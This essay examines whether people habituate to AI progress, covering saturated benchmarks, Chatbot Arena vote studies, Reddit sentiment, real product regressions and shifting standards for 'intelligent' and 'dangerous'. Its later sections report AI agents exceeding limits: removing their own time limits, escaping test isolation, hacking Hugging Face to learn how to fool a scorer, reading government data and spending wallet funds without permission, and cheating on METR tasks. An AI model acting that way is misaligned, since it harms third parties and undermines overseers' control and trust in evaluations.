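OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. It was the first AI most of its users had ever talked to, so their baseline was close to zero. But Epoch dates the model behind it, GPT-3.5, to March 2022, and OpenAI had released InstructGPT, an earlier model that could follow instructions, that January. ChatGPT made months of existing progress visible at once by putting it in a free, simple product. Obsolete adds that the gap between public releases and the best available technology then narrowed as competitors hurried out new models. It predicts that nobody will repeat the shock of GPT-4 unless AI begins to automate AI research.

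On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. For 42%, there is a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. Leech and colleagues point out that AI systems had struggled with simple school word problems only five years earlier.

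OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. This was a substantial step by the standards of mathematics, and mathematicians treated it that way.

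Quanta Magazine describes an OpenAI model's counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, announced on May 20, as the first historically significant proof by AI. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. With the October release, the count had gone from one to ten to 372 in less than five months. These numbers exaggerate the growth in ability because they also depend on how many problems OpenAI tried. For the October release, it tried about 4,000 and got results on 9% of them. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, presumably on a different selection of problems.

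OpenAI's publishing decisions also shaped the event. The model was internal, so outsiders could not watch it improve. Had OpenAI published one result a day instead, the same work would have filled just over a year of announcements, and by spring few people outside mathematics would have been reading them. The actual release shocked mathematicians, but everyone else could easily have missed it, because most people would have struggled to follow any of the papers and would have found ChatGPT unchanged that evening.

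The first premise therefore fits typical releases since late 2024, as measured by Epoch's index. But it doesn't fit how people experienced ChatGPT, or how at least one profession experienced the October release. The argument can still hold only if such shocks are rare or wear off quickly.

### When a test is solved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. That October, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, henry (2026), a writer for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that Astra had solved the last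 problem in the set that no model had solved.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but the March results show no sign that this gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch had withheld and only 25% of the ones OpenAI could see.

Tier 4 was a fixed reference for just over a year, and its past scores still show how much AI improved in that time. It can no longer measure further progress because a model far better than Astra could gain at most 2.4 percentage points, which is less than the difference one or two problems make.

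Researchers then turn to harder tests, on which scores start low again. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 of Erdős's problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. Suppose the best model solves 10% of them. Someone who remembers Tier 4 will be astonished that AI solves any, while a newcomer may take the score as evidence that AI is bad at mathematics. Newcomers can make this mistake each time a harder test replaces an easier one. It resembles the generational amnesia that ecologists describe.

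A test can lose its value before models have solved it, as SWE-bench Verified did. In February 2026, OpenAI said that models had seen some of its problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Dropping a flawed test is sensible, since a model that has seen the answers looks better than it is, but it interrupts the series of scores. Scores were hard to compare even before then. Obsolete gives GPT-5 a score of 65%, lower than the older o3's 72%, presumably because different testers used different software to run the models.

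Epoch's index is meant to bridge these breaks by linking old and new benchmarks through models that were tested on both. The links are imperfect, and Epoch's estimates for old models shift slightly as it adds new results.

METR has also run short of hard tasks for measuring time horizons. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that even the enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, METR calculated a horizon of about 11 hours with the cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts excluded and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR endorsed none of these figures. A missing point on its graph can therefore mean that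 METR has run out of long tasks, but a reader could easily mistake it for a pause in progress.

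## Rising standards among AI users

Users have complained that almost every popular chatbot got worse after its launch. Sometimes the company has changed the model. But users could make the same complaint about an unchanged model if they compare it with better ones they have tried since. That would support the second premise of the habituation argument, that people judge each step against recent AI rather than a fixed earlier state.

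To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need people to judge unchanged models over a long period without knowing which ones they are judging. The website Chatbot Arena has collected judgements of this kind since 2023. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side, then votes for one, calls it a tie or says both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

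### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs in which both models had a fixed version, either a dated version that its company publishes as unchanging, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro" because a company can reassign such a name to a newer model.

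For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, which is fast given an average share of 17.1%. The simplest evidence comes from fourteen pairs that received at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The speed of the rise is less certain than its direction. Most of the votes (92%) came in 2024, and the typical vote went to a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months. The study therefore combines many short, overlapping periods and follows few models from beginning to end. Its month-by-month estimates put verdicts 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or about 1.2 points a month. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. A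 rise of between one and two points a month is a safer summary than 1.71.

### How a higher standard changes the votes

Chen and colleagues describe each vote with a simple formula. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and let r be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter says "both are bad" when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

In other words, even the better answer falls short. Otherwise the voter picks the better one. (The formula leaves out ties.)

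Suppose models A and B answer six prompts, and a voter privately scores each answer out of 100.

| Prompt | Score for A | Score for B | Vote if r = 55 | Vote if r = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | A | A |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | A | A |
| 3 | 60 | 75 | B | B |
| 4 | 65 | 55 | A | Both are bad |
| 5 | 58 | 50 | A | Both are bad |
| 6 | 50 | 62 | B | Both are bad |

With a threshold of 55, the voter finds at least one acceptable answer to every prompt, and A wins four of the six votes. With a threshold of 70, the voter rejects both answers to three of the prompts, and A wins two of the other three, so its share of the wins is two thirds in both cases.

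The formula doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. If the higher threshold had removed only prompts that A had won, A's share would have fallen. The reason to expect a stable ranking is that people can choose the better of two answers on a screen without holding a standard in mind, so a change in their standard should matter less.

The real votes followed much the same pattern as those in the table. Votes for a single winner became less common, and ties barely changed. From January to August 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the wins showed no trend. If voters had simply become careless, that share would have drifted towards 50%. The 2023 results are less clear, because the stronger model's share dropped by up to 9 points and only partly recovered, but Arena then had few votes and a small set of early models.

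The votes can't show whether people raised their standards or checked answers more closely. If the voter in the table kept the threshold at 55 but noticed more faults, and so took 15 points off every answer, all six votes would be the same as with a threshold of 70. Chen and colleagues count both changes as becoming pickier. The difference matters for the second premise because someone who has learned that chatbots invent references may check answers more carefully without comparing them with any better AI.

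### The same voters and the newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because the raters change. Enthusiasts buy it first and like it, and less enthusiastic customers come later. If this fully explained falling ratings on Arena, no individual voter would have become harsher.

Chen and colleagues compared each voter's own votes over time and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month among 24,508 voters whose votes were at least a month apart. In a stricter test, limited to cases in which the same voter had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month. That estimate rests on only 11,642 votes and is much less precise.

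Newcomers were harsher too. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair. By August 2024, first votes were 11.6 points harsher than in May 2023. Newcomers can't have picked up their standard by voting on Arena, so they presumably brought it with them, perhaps from using other chatbots. This pattern differs from generational amnesia because the newcomers judged the answers of 2023's AI more severely than people had at the time, even though they may have known nothing about that AI.

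Both results rely on Arena identifying voters by network address. Arena can count colleagues in one office as a single voter, and can count someone who returns from a new address as a newcomer. If some of the "first votes" came from regular visitors, the evidence about newcomers is weaker than it appears. The researchers could also follow only 6% of voters for at least a month, though these voters cast 29% of the votes.

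Chen and colleagues also tested whether voters become harsher just after seeing a strong model and found no such effect, so voters weren't simply comparing each answer with the last model they had seen. This fits a standard that builds up over many encounters, as in Helson's adaptation-level theory.

These votes on unchanged models can't show how quickly the standard adjusts, which is the quantity T in the moving-baseline model. The average quality of models on Arena rose in almost a straight line, and under steady growth the moving baseline ends up rising at the same speed whatever T is. An irregular period, with a long pause followed by a large improvement, would make T easier to estimate. The arrivals of new top-rated models were not much help either, since verdicts became about 5 points harsher when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 but slightly milder when GPT-4 Turbo arrived a month earlier.

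The straight line is also a problem because anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as public familiarity with the faults of chatbots, would fit the votes equally well. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which researchers give some people stronger AI to use and others weaker AI, then ask everyone to rate the same saved answers.

### Whether the questions or the models changed

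People may also have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. The data include each prompt's language, length and seven difficulty labels, but not its text. Controlling for these factors barely changed the result, and even on easy English prompts the rise was 1.30 points a month. But prompts with the same labels can still differ a lot in difficulty. "Write a poem about autumn" and "write a poem about autumn without any clichés" might well get the same labels, though the second is much harder.

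A fixed model can also behave differently if someone changes the instructions it receives or the limit on how much it writes. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of answers, and only eight of the 40 models they checked passed their test for stability. Answers from one dated GPT-4 version became about 4% shorter each month, while those from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B became about 6% longer. Some of that may reflect what people asked for, but the evidence doesn't establish that many of these models were unchanged. Among the eight stable models, "both are bad" still rose by 1.16 points a month, roughly a third less than the main estimate.

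Arena's web page changed 56 times in the period. Measured only within the intervals between changes, the rise was 1.03 points a month. The estimates vary, but all 28 versions of the analysis in the main set of checks showed a rise. Only an unusual combination of harder prompts and altered models would produce that without any change in the voters.

### Much better models, similar verdicts

Over the same fifteen months, the average rating of models on Arena rose by 245 Elo points. A model picked at random from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024.

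Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill. In the example with six prompts, if both models gained 15 points on every answer while the voter's threshold rose from 55 to 70, the voter would be exactly as satisfied as before and might conclude that AI had stalled.

The two months match partly by luck. The monthly share of rejections fell as low as 13.8% in between and was highest in August 2024. Traffic to the site surged on August 7, and the share of rejections jumped at the same time. If the comparison had ended in some earlier months, voters would have appeared to become more satisfied overall, though by less than the improvement in the models would suggest.

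Newer figures show that users' standards did not keep rising as fast as models improved, at least for the best models. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk based on Arena's data, covers votes between Arena's top 25 models. Before reasoning models, voters rejected both answers about 17–20% of the time. The rate was about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and about 9% in the latest period. For software questions from experts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Creative writing improved less than mathematics.

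These figures don't follow fixed pairs of models, so they can't show whether standards kept rising. Gostev notes that users' prompts and expectations have both changed, and that harder requests can push up dissatisfaction even while models improve. But if people did keep getting pickier, the top models improved faster than users' standards rose, so those standards could have hidden only some of the progress. In the moving-baseline model, improvement can outpace standards when growth speeds up, as it did on Epoch AI's index when reasoning models arrived.

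### Unchanged models as a correction

A company that tracks user ratings needs to know whether a drop comes from a change in its model or in its users. Continuing to collect ratings of old models can help it tell the difference.

Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on pairs involving model X rises from 15% in March to 22% in June, while the share on fixed pairs without X rises by 6 points. That leaves 1 point of the 7-point rise that may be specific to X, so the company has little reason to think X has got worse.

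Chen and colleagues tried this on the eighteen fixed models with the most suitable data. Seventeen had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so a company that looked at one model at a time would have thought nearly all of them were getting worse. Subtracting the changes on pairs that didn't include the model reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

The correction removes the effect of anything that influences all the pairs together, such as harder prompts or harsher voters. People can therefore use it without knowing the cause, but its success is not additional proof that the voters were responsible.

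Companies also use people's judgements to train models, and an answer that a rater marked "acceptable" in 2023 might not have passed in 2024. Combining labels from both years would therefore mix two standards. A company that wants to please today's users should apply today's standard, but it needs the old one to measure how far AI has come. Standards can also loosen. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

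### Quality and danger

The Arena study is the best available evidence for the second premise. But it covers people who enjoy comparing chatbots, and it ends in August 2024, before the first reasoning models. There is no similar study of the general public.

It also measures only people's standards, not their alarm. A voter who rejects two scam emails because they are badly written has given no opinion on whether chatbots should write scam emails, or on whether the models deserve to be called intelligent. Rising standards don't imply that people overlook progress either, since someone who rejects an answer in 2024 that they would have accepted in 2023 has, in one sense, fully taken account of the progress in between. If worry rose with capability, the same person could become both pickier and more frightened.

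### Praise and complaints on Reddit

Unlike Arena voters, people who complain about chatbots online nearly always know which model they are judging. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts made between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit forums about AI. They used a language model to classify each post about a single model as positive, neutral or negative.

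Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%. The neutral share fell, while the positive share hardly changed. Posts about Google followed a similar but less steep trend. Among posts about Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, and the positive share rose from 20% to 35%.

Rising standards alone would not produce such different trends, since many of these people presumably knew about all three companies' models. Rising standards could still be part of the explanation if Anthropic's products improved faster than standards rose and OpenAI's did not. The idea fits the data quite well for the roughly 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI released no new flagship model in that period, and negative posts about the company steadily increased while positive ones declined. But OpenAI did update GPT-4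 during that time, and the forums' membership probably changed too.

Reactions to particular releases often had little to do with how capable the model was. After GPT-4o launched, the share of posts complaining of a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, largely because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most users could not yet try. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model, the share of negative posts rose by 16 points, and many of them came from people who couldn't reach the overloaded service. Claude 4 had the best reception, and the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues link this to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which became generally available at the same time.

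GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release, even though it far outperformed GPT-4 on standard tests. Negative posts rose by 10.3 points. Some users complained that it had disrupted their workflows. Others mourned GPT-4o, which they had come to see as a companion and which OpenAI had replaced without asking them. Sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1. Users' standards for AI evidently include more than problem-solving, and a model that is better at mathematics may still fall short if it is curt.

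Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, also studied the reaction to GPT-5, using 22,411 Reddit comments. Average sentiment fell from 0.479 to 0.435 on a scale from −1 to 1, and phrases like "used to work better" appeared 187 times. This is weak evidence, because only 937 of the comments date from before the release, and 187 is less than 1% of the total. AI agents also did the analysis and most of the writing, and they left errors that a careful reader would catch. The paper reports ten types of user in some places and eleven in others. It also gives an average answer length of 8 for GPT-5 and 898 for GPT-4, which suggests that the GPT-5 test failed.

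### What people hear about a model

On Reddit, a model's reputation may affect what people think of it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much difference a description can make. Each of 162 people used one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Before starting, a third of them saw an accurate web page about their model, a third saw the page of a better model, and a third saw the page of a worse one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might be told that it was GPT-5.

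Before using the model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. Everyone then worked with the model on a picture, a job-related message and some funny acronyms, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, not on how it had been described.

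People's ratings changed most when the model had exceeded or fallen short of their expectations. The quality of their work made no detectable difference, but this result calls for some caution because GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only loosely with those of human judges (who agreed no better with one another). Noisy scores make any connection harder to find, though these were good enough to pick up the difference between better and worse models.

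High expectations went with higher ratings here, whereas on Arena people with more experience of good AI gave lower ones. These results are compatible because the two studies concern different kinds of expectation. A flattering page changes what someone believes about the model in front of them, while a year of using better chatbots changes what they demand from any model. These beliefs and demands can have opposite effects on ratings, and an advertising campaign for a new model might change both.

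Morabito and colleagues go further and argue that votes on sites such as Arena partly measure how well companies manage expectations, but their experiment doesn't show this. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so advertising can affect a vote only if the voter recognises a model from its style. Their argument applies better to surveys and product ratings, where people know what they are using. The study also lasted only one session, so it can't show whether a description's influence wears off after a month of use.

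### Hedonic adaptation as a hypothesis

Psychologists use the term hedonic adaptation for people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after a change for better or worse. Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, apply the idea to AI. They propose that satisfaction S grows with the logarithm of capability C:

S = k log C + b

Here k and b are constants that depend on the setting. Each doubling of capability would then add the same amount of satisfaction, so later improvements would have to be ever larger to please people as much as earlier ones. The model also includes a reference point that moves part of the way towards current capability in each period, a step-by-step version of the moving baseline.

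The Arena votes help to separate these two ideas. People were less happy with an unchanged model in 2024 than they had been in 2023, which wouldn't have happened if satisfaction depended only on the logarithm of capability. So at least the moving reference point seems to be needed. Whether the curve is logarithmic is still an open question.

Ganuthula and colleagues collected no data of their own. Their graphs are hypothetical, and they describe the model as heuristic. They cite a study in which people used ChatGPT less after eight months, but people may use a tool less because they have finished a course or switched to a competitor. The paper is best treated as a set of predictions. One is that steady small upgrades slowly reduce satisfaction. This looks doubtful for the top models on Arena, where rejections have roughly halved since the period before reasoning models.

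### When the product really has got worse

In spring 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. A senior director at the chip company AMD wrote that it could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. On April 16, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported that Anthropic had lowered the tool's default level of reasoning. But it also mentioned another theory, which it called habituation, that users had become used to something that once felt magical and now noticed its flaws.

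A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that the users had been right and traced their complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company had reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. On March 26, it tried to save users money by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasons for what it was doing. On April 16, the company told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words, and a later test linked this to a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

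The underlying models had not changed, and programmers who used them directly rather than through Claude Code were not affected. A product can therefore change while its model name stays the same. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company had trouble distinguishing the early reports from normal variation in feedback. Anyone who relied on those tests in March would have wrongly concluded that users were imagining the problems.

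Anthropic was judging its own conduct, and not everybody accepted its account. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes users who felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies and suspected it of saving scarce computing power. Anthropic denies that it deliberately degrades its models. But its tests had shown that medium reasoning gave slightly worse results, and it chose that setting anyway for speed and longer usage limits, so the users who noticed were detecting a real trade-off.

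Outside measurements don't establish how large the decline was. One security company told Forbes that the quality of Claude's code had dropped by 47%. Another, Veracode, found that the newest Claude model introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for an older model. The two companies measured different things, and Veracode compared models rather than versions of Claude Code.

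InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes earlier faults that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and that also looked like normal variation at first. That October, OpenAI investigated its programming tool Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that a team of engineers found no single large problem but several small ones, including some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun to connect Codex to more external tools and to hold conversations that the program had to summarise more often, both of which can make its work worse. The decline therefore came partly from technical problems and partly from changes in how people used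 Codex.

A test score can mislead people about a decline too. In 2023, researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. It was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who suspected that GPT-4 had never been good at recognising primes and that only its default answer had changed, from "yes" to "no". On a test made up entirely of primes, a model that always answers "yes" gets full marks, so the lower score shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed but not necessarily that its ability declined.

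A fault usually lowers ratings of one product, and the drop should disappear once engineers fix the fault, whereas rising standards lower ratings of every unchanged model at once. In practice the two can overlap. Some users still called Claude Code barely usable after the repairs, perhaps because of another fault, lost trust or higher expectations.

Ines, the hypothetical translator, could test whether her AI tool has got worse or her own judgement has changed. In March she saves the tool's drafts of thirty manual pages and notes which ones she would accept. In June she runs the same pages through the same tool, has a colleague shuffle the old and new drafts together without labels, and judges them all. If she accepts fewer of the new drafts than the old ones, the tool has probably got worse. If she now rejects old drafts that she accepted in March, her standard has gone up or she has become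 better at spotting mistakes. She may well find that both the tool and her judgement have changed.

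## What counts as intelligent and what counts as dangerous

The voters on Chatbot Arena raised the quality they required of an answer. People can also change what they require before they call a machine intelligent or its behaviour dangerous. Continuing to withhold the word "intelligent" mainly causes confusion about what AI can do, but continuing to withhold "dangerous" may lead people to tolerate behaviour they once said would alarm them.

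### Tests of intelligence that settled little

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the Turing test no longer settles whether a machine is intelligent. A program called ELIZA was already fooling people in the 1960s with prewritten reply patterns. Alexander thought that modern chatbots had passed the test or soon would, and that people would conclude that the test was wrong.

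Some scientists in the 1970s suggested that a machine that could beat humans at chess would be truly intelligent. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of possible moves, and most people decided that chess had been a poor test of intelligence.

Researchers then hoped to test intelligence with Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the piano, but replacing "wide" with "narrow" makes "it" mean the door. In the 2010s, several AI scientists said that no machine could solve these without real understanding. Alexander recalls that one of the GPT models later solved them easily, and that some scientists replied that the sentences might have been in its training data.

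According to an old saying, people stop calling something AI as soon as a machine can do it. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, traces this to a folk definition of AI as a computer doing "what we used to think only a human could do". Under that definition, every success removes a task from those that count as AI. Once phones could transcribe speech, many people called it speech-to-text and no longer thought of it as AI.

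But the label can also spread to old methods. Hawley notes that scientists have fitted curves to data for centuries, and that people began calling this "AI" when the term began to attract attention. Someone who says "that's not really AI" may only be reserving the word for a machine with the full range of human abilities. So what people call AI is weak evidence of what they think is intelligent.

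Alexander offers three explanations for why people keep abandoning one test of intelligence for the next, and accepts all of them. Intelligence may be surprisingly easy to imitate, people may be too vain to grant it to a machine, and it may always consist of parts that look unintelligent, so that any system seems stupid once somebody understands how it works. He adds that a single advance tends to look like a trick, but over the whole series the critics seem to be changing their standards.

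### Why the first successes deserve a discount

Moving the goalposts can be right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, explained why in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Nobody knows in advance how much ability a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, because those tasks turned out to have simple solutions.

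Suppose experts believe that ten tasks all require AI of level 100 on some scale of ability. They are right on average but wrong about each task, because the tasks require levels 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190. When AI reaches level 30, it can do two of the ten. Anyone who takes this as proof that AI has reached level 100 is overestimating it more than threefold. A critic who concludes instead that those two tasks must have been easy is correct.

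The discount doesn't last for ever, though. At level 110, AI can do six of the ten tasks and really has passed the level that the experts had in mind. A critic who dismisses the sixth success in the same words as the first is now wrong, and the length of the list should have been a warning. (This assumes that one system does all six. Six separate programs, each with its own shortcut, might have no general ability between them.)

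Yudkowsky didn't apply the discount to everything. He thought Deep Blue's victory mostly showed how far a program could get at chess with methods that were hard to use elsewhere. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, seemed to him to use more general methods, so he took its success as a sign that those methods would go further than he had expected. He conceded that anyone could argue that Go, too, had merely turned out to be easy.

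### Behaviour that sounds frightening until it happens

Alexander's essay extends the pattern from intelligence to danger. In 2010, he writes, it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its creators never wanted, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, he argues, AI had done all of these, and each case had seemed boring.

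One of his examples is an "AI scientist" from the Japanese company Sakana, which wrote and tested simple research papers. It edited its own code to remove a time limit its creators had set. It did this because the coding tool inside it worked by reading error messages and fixing whatever caused them, and one of those messages said it had run out of time.

Another example is OpenAI's o1, codenamed Strawberry. Testers asked it to hack into a protected file, but a mistake in the test setup had put the file out of reach. The model got into a part of the system that should have been closed to it and retrieved the file from there. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but acknowledged that it showed elements of power seeking. Alexander pointed out that the testers had asked for hacking, forgotten to exempt themselves from it and made it very easy.

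Alexander concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". This differs from habituation because it doesn't require repetition: even the first case seems dull. It doesn't require gradual progress either, since even a sudden and extreme act would stop being frightening as soon as an engineer explained it. If he is right, the conclusion of the habituation argument could hold without its first premise, that AI improves in small steps.

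Yudkowsky's selection argument is a reason not to treat every such case as an ignored warning. The first AI to remove its own time limit was always likely to do so for a trivial reason, since trivial reasons are the most common. People who had expected only a scheming machine to do this were right to revise their view.

However, a mundane explanation for a system's behaviour tells us less about its danger than about its intelligence. Learning that a chess program wins by brute-force search shows that it lacks the general ability people had inferred. But a lorry whose brakes fail because of a worn hose is just as dangerous once we know the cause. Such an explanation is reassuring only if it shows that the failure is unlikely to recur or can't get worse.

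### Telling learning from excuse

Someone who changes their standard can show that they are learning by stating the new standard before the next system arrives. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel of prominent researchers, most of whom agreed that AI with general human abilities was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that scores on Winograd schemas, then between 50% and 60%, would not reach 80% or 90%.

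The forecast was a bold claim about a test that machines had barely begun to pass, since guessing between two nouns would already score 50%. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%. That did not refute the forecast, but everyone could see how close it came to doing so, which they could not do for the panel's general view that AI was far away.

It also helps to ask whether the reason for moving the bar predicts anything. Anyone can test the objection "It has only memorised the sentences" by writing new sentences and seeing whether the model fails. "It doesn't really understand" can't be tested until the speaker names something that the model therefore can't do. The table applies this question to three of Alexander's examples.

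| Achievement | Reason for discounting it | What the reason predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | It searches chess moves by brute force | The program will be no use outside chess | Correct |
| A GPT model solves Winograd schemas | The sentences were in its training data | Such models will fail on new sentences | By 2024, Alexander knew of nobody who still said GPT models could not handle pronouns |
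| AlphaGeometry proves new theorems | It works only in one corner of mathematics, on questions few people care about | The same system will not solve important open problems | Correct about AlphaGeometry, but a poor guide to AI, as OpenAI's October 2026 release showed |

The reason given in the AlphaGeometry case was true of that system, but people could easily have mistaken it for a claim about AI in general. Stating in 2024 what a more general system would need to prove would have better prepared a critic for one that solved hundreds of open problems.

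Danger needs the same treatment but rarely gets it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (July 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz suggested a way to recover an older standard. He asked readers to imagine what limits they would have demanded in 2016 if they had heard that in ten years a capable AI would keep trying to escape its test environments, and that its makers would rely on monitors to catch the serious attempts. The exercise is useful, but written commitments from 2016 would be better evidence than what people in 2026 imagine they would have said.

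### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said that its agents had carried it out.

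METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. They counted 1,206 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and more than 700 that had taken part in the attack (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*).

The agents' motive was less dramatic than the scale of their attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of them already had a way to get the answers to their test. They believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they wanted to learn enough about the scorer to fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version of the scorer OpenAI was using did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

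An OpenAI agent also got into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. It dates the breach to June, while the Associated Press dates it to July 18. The files held totals, not individuals' records. OpenAI told the government on September 10 in an email to a department's general address.

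By mid-October OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that they dated from January to October 6, that most were from May or June, and that OpenAI had often taken months to find or disclose them. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Both models went ahead even though their written reasoning included questions about whether the act was allowed or ethical.

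These cases weaken one part of the mundane explanation given in 2024, that o1 got round its test only because nobody had told it where to stop. If that were right, later models should have stopped once they recognised a limit. In July 2026 at least one agent recognised a limit, describing the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents carried on. The other part of the explanation, that the testers' own security was poor, holds up better. OpenAI was running the tests with reduced safeguards. An internal team had noticed some of the forbidden messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand the importance of those messages.

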